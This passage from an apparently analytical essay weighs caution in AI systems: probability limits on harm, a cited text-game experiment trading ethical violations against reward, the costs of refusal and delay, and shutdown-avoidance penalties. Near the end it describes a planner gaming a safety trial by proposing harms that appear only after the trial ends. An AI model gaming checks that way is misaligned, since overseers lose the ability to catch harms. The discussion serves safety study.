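Every one of these methods will sometimes stop people from doing something useful, and under the 0.1% limit the loss can be large. Suppose the new coolant brings benefits worth 10 but has a 0.5% risk of doing 100 worth of damage. On average it is worth 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, but under the limit the chemists must refuse it and keep the older one, which is worth 4. At a risk of exactly 0.1%, refusing the new coolant is worthwhile only if the damage would be more than 6,000, because 0.001 × 6,000 equals the 6 that people give up. A limit on probability alone is therefore a crude rule unless whoever sets it has some idea how bad the harm could be.

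Overman and Bayati measured how much caution lowers the score in a text-based adventure game where the highest-scoring choice is sometimes unethical. They ran each setting ten times for 100 steps and counted an ethical violation only if a better option was available.

| Target rate of violations | Actual rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
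| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest option | 0.0% | 35.0 |

The first reduction in violations did not lower the reward, but cutting them to about 6% lowered it by more than a quarter. The rewards varied a lot between runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. The researchers had also listed these kinds of violations beforehand. Caution about unknown harms probably lowers the reward more, because nobody knows which actions to refuse.

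Refusal can also do harm. Overman and Bayati assume that the default action is harmless, and Turner and colleagues always assign doing nothing a penalty of zero. In 1930, doing nothing meant keeping the older coolants, and Midgley's gas was attractive because it was less dangerous in a kitchen. Delaying an action to run a trial can do harm too. If a trial reduces the expected loss from 1 to 0.21, it is worth running only if the delay causes an expected loss of less than 0.79.

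### Alignment or safety engineering?

Getting a model to state its doubts honestly is part of ELK, so even a narrow view of alignment includes it. Making the model notice more of its own ignorance is a matter of competence on the same view. Turner and colleagues' penalty also belongs partly to alignment, since it is meant to limit the damage when an AI has the wrong goal. It penalises any change in ability, including an increase, so it also discourages an AI from avoiding shutdown.

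Pessimism about unfamiliar events is harder to classify. Christiano could say that an AI with good intentions and too little caution forms beliefs in a flawed way, which is a competence problem. By Dai's boundary, work on pessimism could count as alignment research, because designing it into the AI might be the best solution to a problem that AI didn't create. Trials are ordinary safety engineering, and Google DeepMind's plan lists staged deployment among its remedies for mistakes.

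The classification makes some difference to who can work on preventing these harms. A regulator can require a trial without knowing the model's internals, but only someone with access to the model can read its probabilities or change how pessimistic it is.

The engineering methods also depend partly on alignment. A trial that catches 80% of accidental harms may catch far fewer if the planner foresees the damage and knows when the trial will end, because it can propose a gas whose effects appear later. The sun-cream planner might do the same without foreseeing anything. If its training included one-year trials, the compounds that earned the most would have been those that passed the trial and thinned the ozone layer afterwards.
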